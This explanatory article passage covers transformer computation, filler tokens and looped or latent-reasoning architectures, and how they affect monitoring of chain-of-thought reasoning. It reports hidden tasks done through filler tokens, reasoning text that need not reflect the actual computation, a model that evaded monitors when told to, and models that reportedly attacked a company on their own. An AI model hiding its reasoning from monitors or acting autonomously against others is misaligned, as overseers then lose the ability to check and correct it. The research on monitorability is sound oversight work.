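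This is true in the same sense that a laptop's failure to play good chess is a failure of programming. The prompt is guaranteed to exist, but it may be a complete program for the task, encoded for U15,2, and anyone who could write it would already have solved the problem. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice.

The string can outgrow any context window, so ordinary software has to store it and move the two-symbol window along. Limited memory is a weak objection by itself, because every physical computer has the same limit, but the universal computer in these proofs is the network together with the software that runs its loop and stores the string. The loop also differs from a chatbot's. A chatbot continues the most recent text, while here the model reads the oldest two symbols and the software adds the model's reply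 to the far end of the string.

The prompt or codebook supplies much of the rest. Llama 4's prompt contains all 1,857 rules, so the model only needs to find the right one and copy out the result. In the experiment with random networks, the researchers trained the codebook on the same rules that the system then had to reproduce. The codebook holds 64 numbers for each of 250 symbols (249 plus a stop symbol), or 16,000 numbers in total, which is more than eight per rule. The random network does contribute, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and only the network combines two, but the system as a whole is far from untrained.

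Finally, every step has to be exactly right. The proofs achieve this by restricting the model to inputs that people can check one by one. In normal use, a model constantly receives new text, and no finite test can cover it all. The proofs therefore refute the claim that no prompt could make a model with a loop and unlimited memory carry out a certain algorithm, but they give no reason to expect that a particular model will carry it out when asked.

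### Procedures that training does not find

Transformers can compute parity but often fail to learn it. A shallow transformer with enough precision can compute it in one pass, by averaging the bits with attention and using the feed-forward network to determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Training succeeded at the lengths that Li and colleagues tested, but it usually fails on longer inputs. Training improves the weights in small steps, which works best if a partly correct procedure already gives somewhat better answers. This isn't the case for parity, because someone who knows 49 of 50 random bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity.

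*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that someone who already knows how often each token occurs would have to look at to predict the answer noticeably better than chance. For the parity of *k* particular bits in a string of at least 2*k* bits, the degree is *k*.

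In their main example, the input lists the links between 2*n* points, which form either one ring or two rings of equal size, and the model has to decide whether two given points are connected. Any *n* − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, and the amount of training they needed grew steeply with *n*. The smallest model did not learn the task within 100,000 training steps when *n* was seven or more.

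Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can learn a task efficiently only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They call this limit the globality barrier. They proved the conjecture, under technical assumptions, for one variant of the puzzle with three small rings instead of two. The general claim was still a conjecture in May 2026, according to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026).

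Intermediate steps can overcome the barrier if each one is easy to learn. To find the parity of *k* bits, a model can write the running parity after each bit. Each entry then depends on two tokens, the previous entry and the next bit, so the globality degree drops from *k* to 2. In the ring puzzle, the model can follow the links from one point to the next, which lowers the degree to 3. Transformers learned both tasks easily when their training examples included these steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* also gives a theoretical guarantee for parity over all the input bits that is much better with intermediate steps than without them.

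Letting a model write intermediate tokens is not enough by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to models that may write these tokens but receive no guidance on what to write, and these models also fail on that variant of the ring puzzle.

A model trained on examples with correct steps can still learn the wrong procedure. One model trained on ring puzzles that took 6 steps failed on puzzles of the same size that took 12, because it had adapted to the number of steps in its examples. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by hiding all but the latest step, so that the model had to learn a single step that works at any point. With this method, models trained on up to 30 bits could compute the parity of 50 to 55 bits. For addition, one version trained on 4-digit numbers could add 26-digit numbers, though it needed a rather artificial input format.

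### Rewarding only the final answer

A programmer can write out the steps for parity, but for most hard problems nobody has a large supply of worked solutions. Developers of reasoning models therefore rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were early prominent examples. R1 showed that rewarding correct final answers can be enough to produce long chains of thought, in which the model sometimes rechecks a step or gives up on one approach and tries another.

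This seems to conflict with the globality barrier, since nobody tells the model which steps to write. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on computing the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples of ordinary next-token prediction, the model's most likely response was still a guess without steps, right half the time. But when the researchers sampled responses at random, about a quarter included the steps, and those were almost always right.

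Reinforcement learning then favored the long responses, which included steps, because they were correct more often than the short guesses. Suppose 25% of responses are long and training keeps only the correct ones. It keeps nearly all the long responses but only half of the guesses, so the share of long responses rises to 40%, and a second round raises it to 57%. In these experiments, long responses became the model's default once their share passed about a third. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after relatively few further examples, while the typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

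The architecture did not change, and Tsilivis and colleagues stress that its size and depth were never the problem. Reinforcement learning made the model do regularly what it already did occasionally. Anyone who judged the model by its most likely response just before this stage would have concluded that it performed at chance, although it was close to mastering the task. But reinforcement learning fails if worked examples are exponentially rare in the original data, and it can fail if it starts too early, even though the responses still get longer.

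A model can sometimes learn a step-by-step procedure without worked examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* analyzes a simplified one-layer transformer that receives a starting point and the links of two chains in arbitrary order. The model has to name the last point of the chain containing the starting point, and it may write other points first. Rewarding only the final answer provably leads it to follow the chain link by link, and this procedure also works on chains longer than those in training. A model that moves back and forth along the right chain would also reach the end eventually and earn the reward.

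The proof requires the training data to contain enough easy examples, in which the starting point is close to the end. As these examples disappear, learning long chains becomes infeasible. This fits the negative result of Abbe and colleagues, whose ring puzzles are all equally hard. Reinforcement learning on answers alone works when some of the model's attempts already succeed, either because it has seen worked examples or because some problems are easy.

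### How errors add up

A model that has learned the right step can still occasionally get it wrong. If each of *n* steps is independently correct with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

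Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth lets a model complete a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success. Improving per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate over 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%. Even at 99.99%, a model would practically never complete the 980,400 steps that the Lag system needs for one rightward move on a 100-symbol string.

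Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its problems and errs on 0.2% of steps in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99.9%, but it completes about 57% of 1,000-step problems instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. Dependence can also hurt, for example if one mistake in the text makes further mistakes more likely.

Error correction changes the result even more. If a check finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, 99.9% accuracy per step becomes 99.99%, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. Running each step three times and taking the majority answer instead would raise the chain's success rate to 99.7%, provided the three runs err independently. If one error in ten recurs in every run, voting cannot remove those errors, and the success rate drops back to about 90%. Anyone who argues that long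 chains of thought must fail because errors multiply therefore has to show that the errors go uncorrected. How well models find their own mistakes has to be measured separately, by experiment.

### Text as stored state

Training on final answers rewards a model for writing whatever helps it reach the right answer, whether or not the text describes how it got there. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose in *State over Tokens* that reasoning tokens are best understood as stored state, the information one pass through the model leaves for the next.

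In one analogy, the model is like a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. Each time, the person can read the board and add one word before forgetting again. A sensible person would write down the results needed later, leave out most of the calculation, and perhaps use a private shorthand, so someone else could easily misunderstand what is on the board.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones, so the list is the state it needs to continue. But the list does not reveal the formula. The program could also compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, which would leave 1, 5, 42. Or it could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, which would work just as well but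 produce a list that begins 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

By the same reasoning, a model might write "I need to reconsider this approach" without reconsidering anything. This argument is about what is possible, and Levy and colleagues leave open how often it happens. They suggest that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may incline models to use words with their usual meaning, since a private code would go against that training or require extra computation.

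Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning steps. They put an error into one step, cut off everything after it and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. On grade-school math problems, the preference fell by more than 96% on average in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. On logic puzzles, Gemma 2 9B was right 99% of the time, and it favored the correct answer even more strongly when a step contained an error. It had probably worked out the answer without relying on the written steps. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

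Gemma also failed completely at a bracket-matching task, although a simple classifier could read the current nesting depth from its internal vectors with 82% accuracy. The network had computed much of the information it needed but did not use it to produce correct answers.

A model depends most on the text it writes when it cannot do a task in one pass, such as computing the parity of 50 bits. Even then, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. A model rewarded only for its final answer could swap "odd" and "even" in every intermediate parity it writes, correct for the swap at each step, and score just as well.

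## Serial steps that leave no readable text

A network with dozens of layers may be able to perform many dependent steps without producing text for any of them. How many it does perform depends on what it learned in training, and recent models perform far more than models from a year or two earlier.

### Shortcuts through the layers

Parity shows how a network can replace many steps with a few. A machine that reads the bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 from left to right updates its running parity eight times. A network can instead add neighboring bits in pairs, keeping only whether each sum is odd (1) or even (0).

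| Round | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The final 0 is correct, because the input contains four 1s. Eight bits take three rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls any network a "shortcut" if it reproduces *T* updates of an automaton with far fewer than *T* layers. About log *T* layers are always enough, because a network can combine state changes in pairs, as with the cup shuffles.

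Many automata need even fewer layers. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that automata can be broken down into two simple kinds of part: counters that wrap around like a clock, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind, so the number of layers depends on how many states the automaton has, not on the length of the input. The exceptions are automata that contain something as complex as the five-cup shuffles.

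Training can find these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the five cups, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same length. Harder automata needed more layers, as the theory predicts. But training was unstable, and the training data helped a lot by giving the correct state after every symbol. When they hid most of those states, transformers could fail to learn the five cups, while an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) still learned them.

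Theory is a poor guide to how many layers a trained network will need. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) trained transformers to simulate automata that output numbers, using sequences of 64 symbols, for which theory suggests about six layers should be enough. The transformers reached the target accuracy for more than half of the automata, but often not with six layers. For some automata, even the deepest network missed the target.

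Shortcuts also tend to break on unfamiliar inputs. The one-layer solution to parity depends on counting the 1s, and more than 99% of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 of them, so other counts are rare in training. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and that it dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. The LSTM made no mistakes in either test, and neither did a transformer trained to write out each state and to attend mostly to recent tokens.

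General-purpose language models may not learn such shortcuts. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, for immediate answers to parity problems and to the ring puzzle of Abbe and colleagues. It scored close to chance on both.

### Why meaningless tokens can help

A model can get extra computation from text that contains no information. In a typical test, researchers add the same string after every question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, and the model then has to answer immediately. They call the tokens in this string filler tokens, or pause tokens if they use a special symbol. Although the string doesn't change, each token has its own vector in every layer, and these vectors can take in information from the question.

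Filler dots add parallel work but no serial depth. Any path from the question to the answer still passes through the layers only once, however many dots it includes, because a dot that appears regardless of what the network computed can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written step does. Filler therefore doesn't change the network's opaque serial depth, which is the length of its longest serial computation without a readable step.

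A network asked "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" can use filler to look up 74 at some positions and 6 at others, but it still needs a later layer to add them.

London and Kanade proved in 2025 that pause tokens make transformers more expressive. Svete and colleagues, who build on that proof, explain that attention compares tokens in pairs, which limits a transformer to about *n*² parallel operations on *n* tokens. A problem that needs *n*³ parallel operations may not fit within that limit, even if it takes only a few rounds. Adding enough pause tokens raises the limit so that the problem fits. But a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 however many pause tokens it gets.

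Early experiments found little practical benefit from filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers can use dots in place of a chain of thought on certain parallel tasks, but only after special training. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, answered ordinary questions no better with filler than without it. Pfau and colleagues warned that this result might not hold for larger models.

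Later models did benefit from filler tokens. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests from inserting spaces, periods or similar tokens into the prompts of fairly small open models. The type of filler mattered, since more than 64 copies of a special padding token badly hurt performance in every model but one.

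### How much frontier models gain from filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with reasoning switched off. The tasks included evaluating expressions with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and multiplying two four-digit numbers. The prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows percentage accuracy for seven of the models.

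| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

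Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. This figure and those for both GPT models are less reliable, because the researchers could not insert filler into these models' replies themselves, which may have skewed the comparison. Even the clear gains are much smaller than those from a written chain of thought on the same problems.

Some of the benefit of filler tokens may come from something other than extra work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from reading anything before them, and accuracy on multiplication still improved. The filler therefore cannot have held any computation about the numbers, but it may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

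*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides better evidence that filler can hold such computation. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions that add a number to a recalled fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. To see what the filler positions contained, the researchers applied the network's final output step to vectors from earlier layers, which shows the token each vector is closest to predicting. On questions like the tungsten one, the first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared, but the sum did not.

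To test whether the model uses these values, they took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They then replaced the cached keys and values at one question's filler positions with those from its partner. The partner's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Filler helped even more on short chains of equations, where each value depends on the one before, raising DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. It does not seem to have added serial depth, because the values formed in the same order of layers as they did without filler, only spread over more positions. With written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The chains were probably already short enough to fit into the layers, and filler helped the model complete them more reliably.

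Filler can also support a second task that the text doesn't reveal. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. It replied "N/A" for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was no less accurate with filler. Filler made no significant difference on two harder hidden rules.

When a model writes only a row of dots, an observer can learn nothing from the text but may learn a lot by inspecting the network's vectors. Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, using an automatic method that was not given the right answers. Their tasks had clear intermediate values, such as numbers and city names, and reasoning with less clear-cut steps could be harder to decode.

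### Planning ahead

Because a model can use the vectors of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, training can favor vectors that hold information the model will need several tokens later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports an example in rhyming couplets by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its vectors contained features (patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept) for "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

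The researchers tested whether the model was using these features by changing them. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The model had chosen a target word in advance and built the line toward it.

Xu and colleagues found much less foresight in chains of thought. They trained small add-on networks to predict a model's final answer from its vectors at each point in its reasoning. On parity problems, the predictions were about 50% accurate until the model had counted the last digit, then over 90% accurate. On the ring puzzle, the networks could predict the answer only once the model had traced a complete path. On simpler questions, the vectors sometimes contained an early hint of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to rough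 pattern matching.

The two findings are compatible. Picking a rhyme takes little more than a lookup, so the word can be ready at the line break. The parity of a long string has to be computed, and the model's vectors can't contain the answer until that is done. The parity result is therefore good evidence that the written steps contribute to the answer on such problems, but much weaker evidence that a model could not hide an intention, because deciding to do something may take as little computation as choosing a rhyme. The add-on networks could also miss information stored in a form they can't decode, and Xu and colleagues tested only two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

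### Performance with reasoning switched off

Recent models can do much more than earlier ones without a chain of thought. In the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the arithmetic problems without reasoning or filler, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. These included tasks that require an immediate number, which leave no room to reason in the answer or in tool calls. OpenAI gives no scores for these tests. It considers the ability a concern because monitors can examine only the model's actions, and it has no plans to let customers switch reasoning off.

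The system card does include an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, of Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics without a chain of thought. The time horizon is how long people take to solve problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

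*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) had found that this kind of time horizon doubled roughly every year. At that rate, an increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about three years. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different tasks, but even half the measured increase would be well above the trend.

The 30.9-minute horizon doesn't show how long Astra reasons silently or how many serial steps it takes. People multiply large numbers one digit at a time, but a network can do much of that work in parallel, and it may recall a method that a person would have to work out. The cause of the jump is also unclear. Reports differ on whether Astra reuses its layers, and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that making a model larger would have the same effect.

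### A reward for using fewer layers

Developers have a commercial reason to let hidden computation grow, since shorter outputs cost less to produce. *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning* (Pavlova, Koroliuk et al., 2026) proposes training models to do less of it. When the next token is easy to predict, a model can use its remaining layers to prepare for later tokens. The proposed design rewards the model for skipping those layers, so that it has to do more of its reasoning in text.

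They add a small "exit head" after every fifth layer, which gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, the token's vector passes unchanged through the remaining layers to the output. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate the original network and to exit where the prediction has already settled. In the second, reinforcement learning uses this reward:

reward = task score − λ × (average exit layer) − β × (difference from the original model)

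Raising λ pushes the model to exit earlier, which may reduce accuracy. The β term keeps its output close to the original model's.

Pavlova and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with questions about what characters in a story know and believe. During reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, while the share of layers in use fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. The model mostly learned to skip its last layers, and it stopped earlier on very predictable tokens, such as the end of "walkie-talkie".

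So far, the model's hidden computation has shrunk only slightly, and Pavlova and colleagues have not yet tested whether its chain of thought became easier to monitor. The reward also depends on the average exit layer, so a model could lower that average by writing many easy tokens while still using every layer for the few hard ones.

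## Recurrence built in by the designers

In a standard transformer, only the sampled token gets from the top layer back to the bottom, and it carries at most about 17 bits. Designers can build a wider path by running the same layers several times before each token, feeding back a vector in place of a token, or feeding back both. All of these designs let a model do more computation between readable steps, but they differ in how far that computation can build up.

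### Looping a block of layers

A looped transformer runs a block of layers, passes the block's output vectors back to the block's first layer, and repeats this several times before it predicts a token. Every loop uses the same weights, so extra loops add depth without making the model larger. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the effective depth as

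effective depth = *L*(fixed) + *T* × *L*(loop)

where *T* is the number of loops, *L*(loop) is the number of layers in the block, and *L*(fixed) is the number of layers outside it, which run once. Four ordinary layers and a four-layer block that runs 32 times give a depth of 4 + 32 × 4 = 132.

Looping adds no new path between tokens. If each loop keeps its own KV cache, a 32-layer network that loops twice works like a 64-layer network whose upper half has the same weights as its lower half. What the second loop computes at one token can reach the first loop at the next token only through the sampled token. The amount of computation the network can do per token without showing it in the text is therefore limited, and the limit rises with the number of loops.

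The best-known example, Huginn (Geiping and colleagues, 2025), loops only its middle layers. The number of loops varied during training and rarely reached 64, but the finished model could make use of that many. Ouro, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company ByteDance, loops its whole stack four times, so the 48 layers of the larger version act as 192. Loopie (Gao and colleagues, 2026) loops only twice.

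| Model | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro | 1.4 or 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie | 20 billion, about 2 billion of them active per token | 2 |

Looped models learn by ordinary next-token prediction. Several recent designs, including Ouro, also apply the training loss to the prediction the network would make after each earlier loop, which helps keep training stable.

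The largest model in the table uses the fewest loops, mainly because a second loop takes about as much computation as a second set of layers but adds no new weights. Researchers had long found that, for the same computation, *N* times the parameters works better than *N* times the loops. Loopie's designers say they overcame this disadvantage, but with only two loops. Adding loops can also make training unstable. In experiments by Fu and colleagues in 2026, small looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, though a stabilized version could train with twelve.

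These comparisons come from a literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026). The post's author had an AI model write the summary and had not read most of the papers, so the details may be unreliable. The trend is also loose, since Ouro is smaller than Huginn and loops far less. The author knew of no direct test of many loops in a frontier-scale model.

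### Feeding back a vector in place of a token

In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model reasons without sampling tokens. The last layer's vector at one position becomes the input to the first layer at the next position. One special marker starts this phase and another ends it, after which the model writes its answer as ordinary text. Researchers call the sequence of vectors a latent chain of thought.

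Each vector passes through the whole network, so a 32-layer model that takes ten such steps runs 320 layers of computation in sequence without producing a word.

Training is difficult because nobody knows what the vectors should contain. Coconut trains them indirectly, by how well they help the model predict the correct answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes two later methods that learn from written reasoning. In CODI, the same network acts as a teacher that writes out its steps and a student that uses vectors instead. Training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer to resemble the teacher's. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that has to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector.

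Ferreira and colleagues compared these methods in versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. On grade-school math, a model that answered immediately got 25.5% right, compared with 55.5% for CODI, 56.1% for SIM-CoT, and 61.9% for a model that wrote out its steps. Reasoning in vectors therefore gave more than four fifths of the gain from written steps. On common-sense questions, the model that answered immediately did best, so neither kind of reasoning helped.

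### Fusing a vector with the token

In the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues, the model still samples a token at every step, but the top-layer vector comes back along with it. The next input is

*W*ᴴ*h* ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ*e*)

Here *h* is the top-layer vector from the previous step, *e* is the sampled token's own vector, and *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The returning vector supplies the content, and the token's vector determines how much each part of it is scaled. Wang and colleagues worried that if they added the two vectors instead, the model might learn to ignore the returning one, though they saw no sign of this in small tests.

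The feedback interferes with the parallel training that makes transformers practical. The input at token 100 depends on the top-layer vector from token 99, which depends on the one from token 98, so exact training would have to process each text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues approximate this with repeated passes. The first pass processes the whole text as usual. The second moves every top-layer vector one place to the right, combines it with the token there, and processes the whole text again in parallel. With *k* passes, the model is trained on *k* − 1 steps of feedback.

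Extra passes take a lot of compute, so about 75% of training used a single pass. When the rest used two passes, the model became unstable once the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. Adding a third pass to just 3% of the training batches fixed this, and the model then stayed stable for 1,000 passes. It is unclear why three passes are enough.

The one-billion-parameter models matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The feedback added less than 1% to the computation per generated token. The models also tended to write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of their intermediate results stay in the vectors.

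Wang and colleagues point out that the feedback does not add serial steps per token. It does change which steps people can read, because the vectors can carry a long computation back to the bottom layer while the model writes ordinary text. The opaque serial depth therefore grows with the length of the output, as it grows with the number of latent steps in Coconut, whereas in a looped transformer it stops growing at the next token.

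### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, in part of its network. The site compared the method to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

Safety researchers objected immediately. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's "few redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He noted that after several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July, investigators had few ways to work out what happened besides reading the models' chains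 of thought. Several others told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the method and take it further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that "confused reporting" risked starting a race toward AI models that can't be monitored. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised more details about the architecture later.

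If the figure is right, Astra is nothing like a model with hundreds of loops. Depth also matters more for monitoring than how a network achieves it, so a 32-layer model that loops twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer one. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* found the statement reassuring for these reasons and guessed that Astra used three or four loops.

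Astra could still be much deeper than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the statement compares it only with GPT-4, a model from 2023. If Sol had half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra had twice, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Even a doubling may matter. The same post cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers double a model's time horizon without a chain of thought, so doubling the depth would increase that horizon about sixfold. The researchers had little confidence in the exact number, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers.

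The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a more basic problem, which is that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether Astra would then perform better. Greenblatt also asked whether Astra showed an unusual jump in what it could do without written reasoning, and whether its design would make it natural to build much deeper models next.

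The UK AI Security Institute's time-horizon test suggests that there was such a jump, whatever caused it. The evidence on increasing the number of loops after training comes from much smaller models and is mixed. Huginn works with more loops than it usually had in training. Ouro's accuracy on most tasks stayed about the same when Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang ran it with six or eight loops instead of four. Fu and colleagues' models became unpredictable when run with more loops than they had in training.

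### What OpenAI reported about monitoring

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and acknowledged in the system card that monitorability had declined compared with Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a second model tried to work out what Astra had done. When this monitor could read only the chain of thought, it generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Astra often wrote very little and left out the evidence that the monitor needed, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

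Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks it can solve only by writing that reasoning down. The company judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall and released it on that basis. It also promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that the card does not define that limit.

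### Is the architecture to blame?

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explained why OpenAI had relied on the chain of thought in the first place. OpenAI rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki then gave three reasons why this was becoming less reliable:

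1. Models increasingly reason while they communicate with people, use tools and work with other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the line between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

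None of these is the architecture, and Pachocki had already written on X that the trend did not depend on architectural changes. The system card also rules out architecture as the cause of Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it does not say the same about the jump in what Astra can do without a chain of thought.

The third reason has the most public evidence. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI has published it for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. Ordinary transformers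 would therefore probably also become harder to monitor as they get better at predicting text.

But a new architecture can itself improve pretraining. The full-bandwidth transformer predicts text better than a standard one after the same amount of training, purely because of its design. If looping helped Astra in the same way, some of the improvement that Pachocki attributes to pretraining came from the architecture.

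OpenAI's later research supports this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study that Pachocki helped to supervise, found that lower perplexity and "some architectural changes" both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It also supports Pachocki's second reason, since reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Together, the evidence suggests that monitorability would have declined even without looping, though looping may have contributed.

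Pachocki's reasons explain a decline that has already happened, so they also don't address the critics' main worry, which is what comes next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard with proper technical specifications. As Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report on the monitorability of their models. The system card reports on it in detail, but outsiders cannot use the card to check the depth or find out whether OpenAI can raise it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow.

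### Testing looped models

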